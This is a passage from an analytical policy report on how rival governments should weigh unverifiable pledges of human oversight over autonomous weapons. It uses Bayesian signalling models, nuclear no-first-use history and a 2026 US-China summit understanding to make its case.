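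A suspicious rival would notice that an honest sender gives up almost nothing by accepting a binding restriction. If the Pentagon had no plans for fully autonomous weapons, it could have accepted the restriction and kept the supplier. Instead it gave up the supplier to keep the option. CSET observes that commitments on AI can be more credible when governments and companies send compatible messages, and here the Pentagon and its supplier were in open conflict.

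The Pentagon's defenders can answer that the dispute was about who sets the limits. A government with excellent oversight might still refuse to let a supplier decide what its forces may do, and might fear losing the software during an operation because of a disagreement over a clause. This is plausible, and a rival could test it by watching whether the Pentagon writes the same limits into a rule of its own.

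The Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in September 2026, is even harder to interpret. Putting one commander in charge of autonomous weapons could make it clearer who is responsible for them, and a single command could train operators to a common standard. But the command's budget and promotions could also depend on fielding more of these weapons. A rival would learn more from how many testers and lawyers the command employs, and whether they can delay a deployment, than from the command's existence.

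The Senate bills of June 2026 on human responsibility are limited evidence of better oversight, because sponsors give up little by introducing a bill and it binds nobody until it becomes law. The bills could also mean that senators consider the existing rules too weak. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasts the Defence Secretary's call for AI adoption at "wartime speed" with a slower Congress, and argues for a minimum level of human involvement set by statute. If Congress passed such a minimum with few exceptions, a later administration could not lower it by memo, which would make it similar to the law in the tied-hands example.

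China's rivals have less evidence to interpret than America's do. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and robotic "wolves". The display showed that China is investing in such systems, but not how it supervises them. In April 2024 it dissolved its Strategic Support Force and created a separate Information Support Force. Like the new American command, this could mean clearer responsibility or simply a greater effort to fight with networks and data. The other American cases have no obvious Chinese equivalent. Chinese suppliers don't sue the defence ministry over limits on the use of their products, and no Chinese test office publishes annual reports to a legislature. An observer counting damaging acts would therefore find more in the United States, partly because the public there can find out about them.

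These acts may be better evidence because they were probably not aimed at a rival. Hegseth was probably not thinking of Beijing when he cut the test office. As CSET notes, not all signals are intentional, and a government has less reason to stage an act that it does not expect its rival to study.

In the running example, suppose a certification has raised the receiver's belief that the sender is sound to 0.83, or odds of 5 to 1. The sender then does something that 60 per cent of lax states and 40 per cent of sound ones would do. This multiplies the odds by two thirds and lowers the belief to 0.77, so the receiver stays relaxed. A second act of the same kind lowers it to 0.69 and puts the receiver back on guard. But this calculation assumes that the two acts are independent evidence. If the staff cuts and the contract dispute both came from one minister's impatience with restrictions, the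 second adds less evidence than the first, and a receiver that counts them separately will become too suspicious.

### Why it is harder to look safe than to look dangerous

These difficulties also arise outside AI. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states generally find it harder to signal that their goals are compatible with another state's than that they are willing to fight.

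One reason is that even honest states must sacrifice something to reassure a rival. A leader who intends to fight loses nothing by making a public threat, because he does not expect to back down. If he buys weapons to show that he is serious, he can use them in the war. A peaceful state that gives up weapons to reassure one rival becomes weaker against its other enemies. It may therefore prefer to give up fewer weapons, and a hostile state can then do the same with little sacrifice.

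Yoder finds this problem even with purely defensive weapons. Many hostile states will also buy them if they are cheaper and more effective than offensive ones, so the purchase reveals little. Buying them when they are less effective is more credible but leaves an honest state less secure. A rule that an officer must approve every strike creates the same difficulty, because it is most convincing when it slows the state's weapons, and that delay also helps enemies who never heard the certification.

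Power shifts make reassurance harder as well. A hostile state that is growing stronger has good reason to cooperate until it no longer needs to. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, when cooperating with US-led institutions made sense whether China was peaceful or was hostile and waiting to grow stronger. By contrast, a rising state that threatens to fight while it is still weak will probably be even more willing to fight once it is strong, so its rival can use the threat to predict its later behavior.

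Finally, the other side often can't tell why a state acted. China may want the disputed waters of the South China Sea for their natural resources or its national identity, which would matter little to the United States, or to control trade routes, which would matter a lot. If China wanted to control trade routes, it would want to claim a harmless motive instead. A state bargaining over a known dispute has the opposite incentive, because saying which issue it cares about most helps it win concessions on that issue. Hegseth's staff cuts also have both harmless and alarming interpretations, and any government that made them would say they were about efficiency.

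Yoder's argument is about whether states have compatible goals, and it applies only partly to oversight. Disarming to show goodwill is mostly a sacrifice, but a state that improves its control over its drones also has fewer accidents. That benefit offsets part of what an honest sender gives up, as with reducible costs. The offset is largest for controls that commanders want anyway, such as a working recall order, and smallest for controls that slow them down.

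Yoder does not think reassurance is impossible. One of his suggestions is that the receiver keep up some limited opposition whatever the other side does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending. In the examples above, suppose the rival announces that it will lower its guard only halfway, even for a state it believes, and that this reduces the value of being believed from 10 to 5. A lax state would no longer pass the law with secret exceptions, which costs it 6, while a sound state would still accept the 0.8 cost of an honest version. But the lax state would still gain from the two copies that cost 3.4 and 4. The rival would also give up half the benefit of relaxing towards a state that deserves it.

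### When power and governments change

Reassurance is even harder in the case Patell and Guest examine, where powerful AI might give the United States a decisive advantage over its rivals. They identify two problems, which they call *power shift* and *type shift*.

The power-shift problem is that a cost that looks large today may look small compared with what a state could gain later. Suppose a rival would start a preventive war unless the United States reassured it, and the war would cost the United States 10. A restrained United States would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60 if it also expected to gain 50 by dominating its rivals later. Any cost large enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore also deter the restrained one. This reverses the separation condition, because being believed is worth more to the aggressive type. Patell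 and Guest prove that, in their model, this prevents both sunk costs and installment costs from separating the two types.

Tied hands can still protect the rival in this model. If breaking the commitment brought a penalty of more than 50, even an aggressive government would keep it. Both types would then make the commitment, so the rival would not learn which one it faced, but it would be safe from either. A penalty can likewise make a certification useful without making it informative. If the penalty for a false certification were so severe that lax states improved their oversight before certifying, their rivals would be better off than if those states had stayed silent.

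For oversight, where a lax state has no such dominance to gain, the type-shift problem is probably the more serious of the two. Any government can be replaced, and one that stays in office can change its mind. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back from preventive war only if the chance that a restrained government will turn aggressive is no greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is the rival's loss from fighting the war and *V* is its loss from being dominated. If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, the limit is 20 per cent. If the chance of a change is 3 per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes that limit in the eighth year.

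A certification loses its value in much the same way. Suppose that 5 per cent of sound states become lax each year, and no lax state improves. A receiver's belief that starts at 0.83 falls to 0.79 after one year, just above 0.75 after two, and 0.71 after three, so the receiver goes back on guard in the third year unless it gets new evidence. Even a receiver that was certain at the start would go back on guard in the sixth year.

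Patell and Guest suggest continuing diplomacy because renewed assurances can help. They also suggest arrangements that are harder for one person to reverse. The Pentagon runs its most secret projects as Special Access Programs, and the Defence Secretary can waive normal reporting for some of them, so that only a few members of Congress and their staff learn about them. Banning such waivers for weapons developed with powerful AI would let more legislators object, but it might also alert other countries that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest warn that updating Directive 3000.09 could backfire in the same way if rivals concluded that Washington knew about some new capability and hurried to develop their own.

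Patell and Guest consider another option, depositing valuable assets with a third party that would keep or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They think AI chips are a promising asset because their owner could keep using them remotely while they sat in another country. That avoids the problem of a state waiting to get its deposit back and then misbehaving. But a deposit that seems large now might matter little to a state made rich by AI, and a state with overwhelming military power might take it back.

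A third party could probably tell whether one country had attacked another, but it would find a breach of oversight much harder to establish. Neither government would want to risk its chips on a dispute about what counts as human judgement.

### Removing the option altogether

If a state can't attach a large enough penalty to misconduct, it could try to make misconduct impossible. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The state might build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. It might also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

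Patell and Guest present these ideas as speculative, and the obstacles are considerable. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse certain requests reliably. A rival would have to confirm that the systems it knew about had the promised limits and that no other systems existed. Every later generation of systems would need the same limits, including any that AI systems helped to design. A weapon that fires only after an attack must detect that attack, and its owner would have an incentive to trigger it with false evidence of one.

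Simpler limits are more realistic. A weapon that disables itself outside a permitted area only has to determine its location, which is much easier than determining whether a war has started. A state that certified "our drones cannot operate across this border" would be making a narrow claim, but its engineers could build that limit into the drones.

Permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are an even closer model for oversight. Patell and Guest point out that these locks restrain individuals and not the military as a whole, so they don't stop a government that wants to attack. That is a serious weakness in a promise of restraint, but it matters much less in a certification of oversight, where the claim is that no machine or junior officer can act without approval.

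A drone that could not arm itself until an officer entered a code would support a certification better than almost any amount of spending. But a rival would have to examine the lock, make sure that no later software update removed it, and check that no unlocked drones were kept elsewhere. Even a state whose system was sound might hesitate to install the lock, for fear that jamming would block the code. And the lock would ensure only that an officer had entered the code, which the officer might do without looking at the target.

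## When a rival should ignore a certification

A rival is right to ignore a certification entirely, leaving its beliefs unchanged, only if lax states certify as often as sound ones. Four premises together imply that they do.

| Premise about lax states | Source of credibility that denies it | A lax state that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| They gain if their rival thinks them sound | Different interests | One that fears its rival would mistake a misfire for an attack |
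| Exposure is improbable or harmless | Audience costs and reputation | One whose voters or allies would find out and punish it |
| They can certify without an act that costs them more than it costs sound states | Costly signals | One that would have to let testers stop its weapons |
| They have no aversion to lying | Reluctance to lie | One whose lawyers refuse to approve the text |

If all four premises are true, a lax state gains by certifying and loses nothing, so every lax state certifies and the receiver learns nothing from a certification. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the receiver should give a certification any weight has to reject at least one premise.

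A rival that judges each deterrent to false certification separately may wrongly conclude that a certification is worthless. Suppose a lax state would gain 10 from being believed. Its expected penalty for a false certification is 6, the testing staff its rival expects to see would cost it 3, and its officials would give up 2 to avoid lying. No single deterrent would stop the state from certifying, but together they total 11, so it stays silent.

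Total disbelief can also undermine itself. Suppose that lax states are deterred only by a slight reluctance to lie, which lowers their payoff by 1, and that being believed is still worth 10. If the rival never relaxes, lax states gain nothing by lying and stop. If sound states keep certifying, the rival should then start believing certifications. But once it does, every lax state will lie for a net gain of 9. The equilibrium lies between these extremes, with a third of lax states certifying and the rival relaxing after one certification in ten. At that rate a lie gains 1 on average, which exactly offsets the reluctance. (Governments do not set their alert levels at random, but a state that cannot predict its rival's reaction is in much the same position.) A certification then raises the rival's belief that the state is sound to 0.75. This is informative but leaves the rival no better off,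 because at 0.75 it is indifferent between relaxing and staying on alert.

### Informative, but not enough to act on

A rival can also be right to do nothing about a certification that it partly believes. The running example put the loss from relaxing towards a lax state at 4, which is far too low if that state's weapons might start a nuclear war. Call this loss *C*, and keep the loss from staying on guard at 1. The receiver should then relax only if its posterior is above 1 − 1/*C*. With a prior of 0.5, that requires

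*m* < 1/(*C* − 1).

| Loss from wrongly relaxing (*C*) | Posterior needed | Largest share of lax states that may certify | Prior needed if one lax state in five certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.995 |

When the loss from wrongly relaxing is 100, a certification can persuade a rival only if no more than about one lax state in a hundred certifies. Even the subjects in the lying experiments were far too dishonest to meet that limit, since roughly a quarter of those with the worse result claimed the better one. If one lax state in five certifies, only rivals that were already at least 95 per cent sure the state was not lax will relax.

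A receiver with a prior of 0.5 should stay on guard at these stakes but still count the certification as evidence. With one lax state in five certifying, the likelihood ratio is 5. Suppose that a defector's testimony later favours soundness by 5 to 1, and a year of exercises without an accident favours it by 4 to 1. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, they give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of soundness, just over the threshold. Without the certification, the odds would be 20 to 1 and the receiver would stay on guard.

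The receiver also makes smaller decisions, such as whether to wait ten minutes for an explanation or shoot back at once when a stray drone crosses the border. Suppose that by waiting it loses 2.5 if the sender is lax and nothing if the sender is sound, while by shooting back it loses 1 in either case. The receiver should then wait if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the sender is sound. If all sound states and half of lax states would certify, a certification raises the receiver's confidence that the sender is sound from 50 to 67 per cent. That is enough to justify waiting, but far from enough to justify sending the alert crews home.

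### How adversaries read no-first-use pledges

Nuclear strategy provides decades of evidence on how governments interpret promises they cannot check. A no-first-use pledge commits a state to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China made one in 1964, the Soviet Union in 1982 and India in 1998. Russia dropped the Soviet pledge in 1993.

Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) found in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* that adversaries of these three states believed their pledges only if relations were already fairly good, or if the state's military had no ability to use nuclear weapons first. Both conditions were rare. More often, relations were hostile and the state had at least a latent ability to strike first, so its adversaries kept assuming that it might.

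In an earlier summary of the research, Talmadge puts the argument more starkly, describing the conditions that shape an adversary's assessment as "independent of the presence or absence of a formal NFU pledge". In this report's terms, the adversary acts as if the likelihood ratio were 1.

In the model, good relations correspond to a high prior, so the receiver was already close to relaxing before the pledge. A state that cannot strike first has removed the option, like the state whose drones cannot arm themselves until an officer enters a code. The pledge accounts for little of the receiver's confidence in either case.

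Adversaries were apparently right to doubt the Soviet pledge. Gural writes in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition*, a short essay on a University of Notre Dame website, that Soviet commanders secretly kept their earlier doctrine after 1982. But one false pledge does not show that adversaries were right to ignore China's and India's. Since making their pledges, neither country has been losing a war badly enough to have a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first, so nobody knows how much the pledges would restrain them.

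A certification of oversight would be harder to believe than a no-first-use pledge in one respect. Adversaries can look for signs that a country is ready to use nuclear weapons first, such as warheads kept mounted on missiles, but they can't see how an officer approves a target. But a state usually has less to gain from lying about oversight, because a secret plan to strike first may be expected to win a war, and lax oversight rarely brings so large an advantage.

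### What the White House noticed during the Berlin Crisis

A government has to notice a statement before it can believe or disbelieve it. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied what caught the White House's attention between 1958 and 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev was trying to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. They collected more than 18,000 documents: State Department cables reporting private conversations, American translations of Soviet broadcasts and press releases, and internal White House papers.

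They labelled about 1,900 passages by hand for whether each conveyed a Soviet willingness to use force, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They added 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports. In most of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped military convoys, but the list also includes the building of the Berlin Wall. They then estimated how much each kind of signal raised the number of White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve, which averaged about 2.5 a week.

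| Soviet signal | Long-run increase in White House documents expressing concern |
|---|---|
| One hostile act | 12–15% |
| One private threat by a senior official | 5–8% |
| One public threat by a senior official | 2–3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

These figures come from the April 2018 preprint, and Katagiri and Min report the same ranking in the published article. This ranking contradicts the audience-cost prediction that public threats should carry more weight than private ones. They attribute it to noise. The American monitoring service recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items about Berlin in those years, written for several audiences at once, and the threats meant for Washington were hard to pick out.

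A rival can misread even a costly public signal by attributing it to domestic politics. In October 1973 the Nixon administration raised the alert level of American forces worldwide to deter Moscow from intervening in the Arab-Israeli war. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate.

The Berlin figures measure attention at least as much as belief. A private message from a senior official usually needs an answer, and drafting one creates documents. The method also counts any concern that appeared around the same time as a signal as an effect of that signal. Khrushchev had no voters to punish him for bluffing, so his public threats may have carried smaller audience costs than an American president's would. Threats also draw attention in a way that reassurances do not, so a reassuring public statement about drones would, if anything, be even easier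 to overlook. This is another reason for a government to repeat its certification in private.

### Missiles aimed at the sea

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Neither side could check the other's missiles, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes, so the pledge seems as strong a case as any for discounting a rival's assurance entirely. Clinton reached a similar understanding with China's Jiang Zemin in 1998.

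Each side had a fairly good reason to believe the other's pledge not to keep its missiles aimed. A government that secretly broke the pledge would have gained only the few minutes needed to aim them again, so both governments probably complied. But because either side could re-aim its missiles so quickly, their direction in peacetime was no guide to their direction in a crisis, and the pledge was nearly useless as reassurance.

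Aiming missiles at the ocean might have helped in an accident, since a missile launched by mistake would fall in the sea. Critics doubted this, arguing that a Russian missile might revert to its wartime target. Any such benefit would have come from compliance, whether or not the other side believed it was happening.

Many controls on autonomous weapons would be easy to reverse. Suppose a drone has a setting that requires an officer's approval before each strike, and an operator can switch it off from a menu. In peacetime, a government could truthfully certify that the setting is on in every drone it owns. A rival could fully believe this and still expect the drones to choose their own targets on the first day of a war. The rival should therefore also consider how long the certification would stay true once a crisis began.

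### When disbelief becomes prejudice

A receiver has good reason to ignore a certification if the sender's incentives or record suggest that a lax state would have made the same one, but not merely because it dislikes the sender. Rivals usually have plenty of grounds for doubt and plenty of dislike for each other, so they can easily mistake a reaction based on dislike for a conclusion based on evidence.

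Some receivers would think worse of the sender whatever it did, seeing a certification as a cover-up and a refusal to certify as an admission. This reasoning is incoherent, because a receiver's confidence in the sender beforehand has to equal the average of the confidence levels it expects to hold afterwards. If its confidence would fall either way, it should have started lower. For example, if nine states in ten certify, and a certification lowers the receiver's confidence from 0.5 to 0.45, then a refusal has to raise it to 0.95.

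A receiver can also count the same evidence twice. Past accidents are a reason for a low prior, while past false statements are a reason to expect a high *m*. Suppose a receiver knows of several accidents but no lies, and sets its prior at 0.2. If the likelihood ratio is 5, a certification should raise its belief to 0.56. A receiver that stays at 0.2 because "you can't trust those people" has used the accidents both to set its prior and to dismiss the certification.

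Imagining the same words from a friendly government can help a rival separate objections to a proposal from distrust of its source. Alberque (2025), in a paper for the research institute Pacific Forum, criticises China's proposal for a no-first-use agreement among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He objects that it leaves out the nuclear-armed states outside the treaty and neglects the purpose of deterrence. Those objections would be just as strong if France had made the proposal. But his warning that it "is not all that it seems" is about China's intentions, so it needs evidence about China.

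In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun used survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to study how people's outlook affects their reading of signals. They found that the Americans who updated their beliefs most readily after a costly signal were those who had needed reassurance least, so the signal pushed hawks and doves further apart.

Growing disagreement does not by itself prove that anyone is prejudiced. Suppose a hawk puts the probability that a state is sound at 0.1, a moderate puts it at 0.5, and both hear a certification with a likelihood ratio of 5. The hawk should move to 0.36 and the moderate to 0.83, so the gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.48 even though both reason correctly. Being a hawk does not justify staying at 0.1, which would require a reason to think that lax states certify as often as sound ones.

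A rival that wrongly dismisses a certification spends money on crews and sensors it doesn't need, and in a crisis it may attack systems that were under control all along. It also gives the sender less reason to keep paying for good oversight, since the sender gets no credit for it abroad. According to Carnegie Endowment research (2026) on nuclear threats, it is similarly risky to dismiss menacing statements as bluff without careful study. The research also cautions against calling too many statements threats, which spreads fear and eventually leaves people numb to real danger.

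### What a pledge can do without being believed

A rival might welcome a certification even if it contains no information. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, takes roughly this view of the AI dialogue and incident channel that came out of the leaders' September summit. Neither has any means of verification or enforcement, and neither would restrain AI development or change the balance of power. She therefore judges them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. These are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, meant to reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation.

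Governments currently have few firmer arrangements to rely on. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference then ended without consensus. Perry World House argues that concern about AI has meanwhile produced modest progress on nuclear risks outside formal arms control.

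A joint pledge can fix the meaning of words. American and Chinese specialists have met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, they found that they needed parallel glossaries, one from each side, to understand exactly what the other meant. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in the dialogue, has called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He wants to keep the two governments from using identical language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

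Even a rival that disbelieved the pledge would understand from such a definition what the pledge meant. A joint pledge that lacked one could do harm, because two governments that use the same words for different things may not discover their disagreement until a weapon has fired.

A written pledge also gives governments a standard to cite later. When American officials accused China of commercial hacking in 2018, they could point to a commitment Xi had accepted in 2015. Other governments can more easily support a complaint when the accused country has already agreed to the rule.

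A certification may most directly affect the sender's own officials. Suppose that all 100 sound states and all 100 lax states certify, so a rival cannot use certifications to tell them apart. In 20 of the lax states, however, officers treat their leader's public words as an order and start checking targets properly. Now 120 of the 200 states are sound, and a rival that knows this should raise its probability that any one of them is sound from 0.5 to 0.6. The certification justifies more confidence because it changed what some senders do, even though it reveals nothing about a sender's original type. This requires the leader's words to reach the officers as an instruction with some authority behind it.

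Finally, a pledge may open a line of communication between rivals. An autonomous system that attacked a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it, according to specialists whose proposals The Straits Times reported. Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for such incidents. But "it was an accident" is also cheap talk, because a government that had ordered the attack would say it just as readily. The call would be more useful if the caller offered something the other side could check, such as the positions of its remaining drones or a recall visible on radar.

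To keep such a channel going, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings on a narrow subject in which both sides see some practical or strategic value. It bases this on earlier US-China dialogues, including one on incidents at sea. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours frequent exchanges between technical experts and would leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust, which suggests that the leaders should not start with a sweeping pledge.

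Shared definitions, a hotline and regular meetings are good reasons to make a pledge and to welcome one, but they don't make the pledge more likely to be true. A government could take part in all three while keeping all its sensors switched on.

### What Beijing and Washington learned in Shenzhen

Each government can ask whether the understanding Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting should improve its view of the other's oversight, even though the understanding was not a certification.

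Whether a rival should ignore a certification depends partly on which of Bessent's two wordings it uses. Hardly any government wants a machine to launch a major military operation by itself, so even a lax state could promise to prevent that and keep its word. A rival would learn very little from the promise because it would already have assumed as much. Under the broader wording, "any military decisions", a lax state would have to break the promise or stretch the meaning of "involved".

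Beijing could plausibly assume that a lax United States would gain from being believed, because China might spend less on guarding against American weapons if it thought they were under firm control. However, an American government that knew its weapons were unreliable might not want Beijing to read every stray strike as an order from Washington, though nothing Bessent said suggests he was considering this.

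Exposure would do the administration little harm. American reporters and members of Congress might well discover that officers were approving targets carelessly, but that would not prove Bessent wrong, because he described what the two leaders think *should* happen. There is also no agreed text to quote against the administration. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails", which could mean almost anything.

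Washington also gave up nothing that a lax state would have refused to give up. Bessent presumably meant to reassure Americans when he separated the agreement from the AI race, but a rival looking for evidence of sacrifice would hear that the United States had made none. An aversion to lying would not have kept a lax state from making the same statement either, because an official can sincerely believe that humans should be involved in military decisions while knowing that those humans spend nine seconds on each target.

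All four premises hold closely enough that Beijing should leave its estimate of American oversight unchanged. Chinese officials also had better evidence than a CNBC interview, because Xi himself was in the room. If Trump told him anything more specific there, Katagiri and Min's findings suggest it would have influenced Beijing more than Bessent's public account.

Washington has even less evidence. China's account of the meeting contained no military pledge, and its general wording about human control was not new. Lonergan quotes the Chinese summary of the September summit, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". If Beijing says much the same thing at every meeting, Washington can't infer from it that anything has changed. Almost all the public evidence that Xi agreed to something more specific comes from the American side.

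Like a lax United States, a lax China would gain if its rival relaxed. Laxity is less likely to be exposed in China, where no independent press or legislature investigates the armed forces. Exposure would also do less damage, because Beijing has not published the pledge it would be accused of breaking. China accepted no costly measure in Shenzhen, and its officials did not have to say anything false about their own forces. Washington should therefore also leave its estimate of Chinese oversight unchanged.

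The Chinese account's omission of the military pledge may be more informative than Bessent's announcement of it. If Beijing thought promises had no consequences and was willing to make false ones, it could have published the pledge and taken the credit, as it did with the nuclear understanding in 2024. Perhaps Xi agreed to less than Bessent described. Perhaps Chinese officials take published commitments seriously and avoided one that their forces might not keep, which would be mildly reassuring about the nuclear understanding but also a little worrying about the drones. Or perhaps they didn't want to give Trump a diplomatic success. Because these explanations have different implications, Washington should not read much into the omission, but it should be less sure than Bessent sounded that the two sides agree.

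The understanding also provides few of the other benefits of a pledge. Without an agreed text, it cannot settle what either side means by human involvement or support a later complaint. No officer in either country has to treat a television interview as an order. It may be most useful for keeping the subject on the agenda of the dialogue agreed in September. Xi's apparent willingness to discuss military AI at all has some value after China stayed out of the A Coruña text.

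The stakes would justify staying on guard even if a statement like the one Bessent reported carried some information. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose work The Straits Times cites, sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. If wrongly relaxing does 100 times as much harm as staying on guard, each government needs to be 99 per cent sure that the other is sound before it relaxes. Even on the generous assumption that sound states are twice as likely as lax ones to make such a statement, a government that began 50 per cent sure would end up only 67 per cent sure.

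Either government could learn more by proposing that both publish the same sentence, in English and Chinese, with a definition of "involved". Agreement would give each side a text to hold the other to, though it would not show how Chinese or American officers treat a machine's recommendations. If Beijing declined, Washington would have more reason to doubt that Xi had agreed to what Bessent described.
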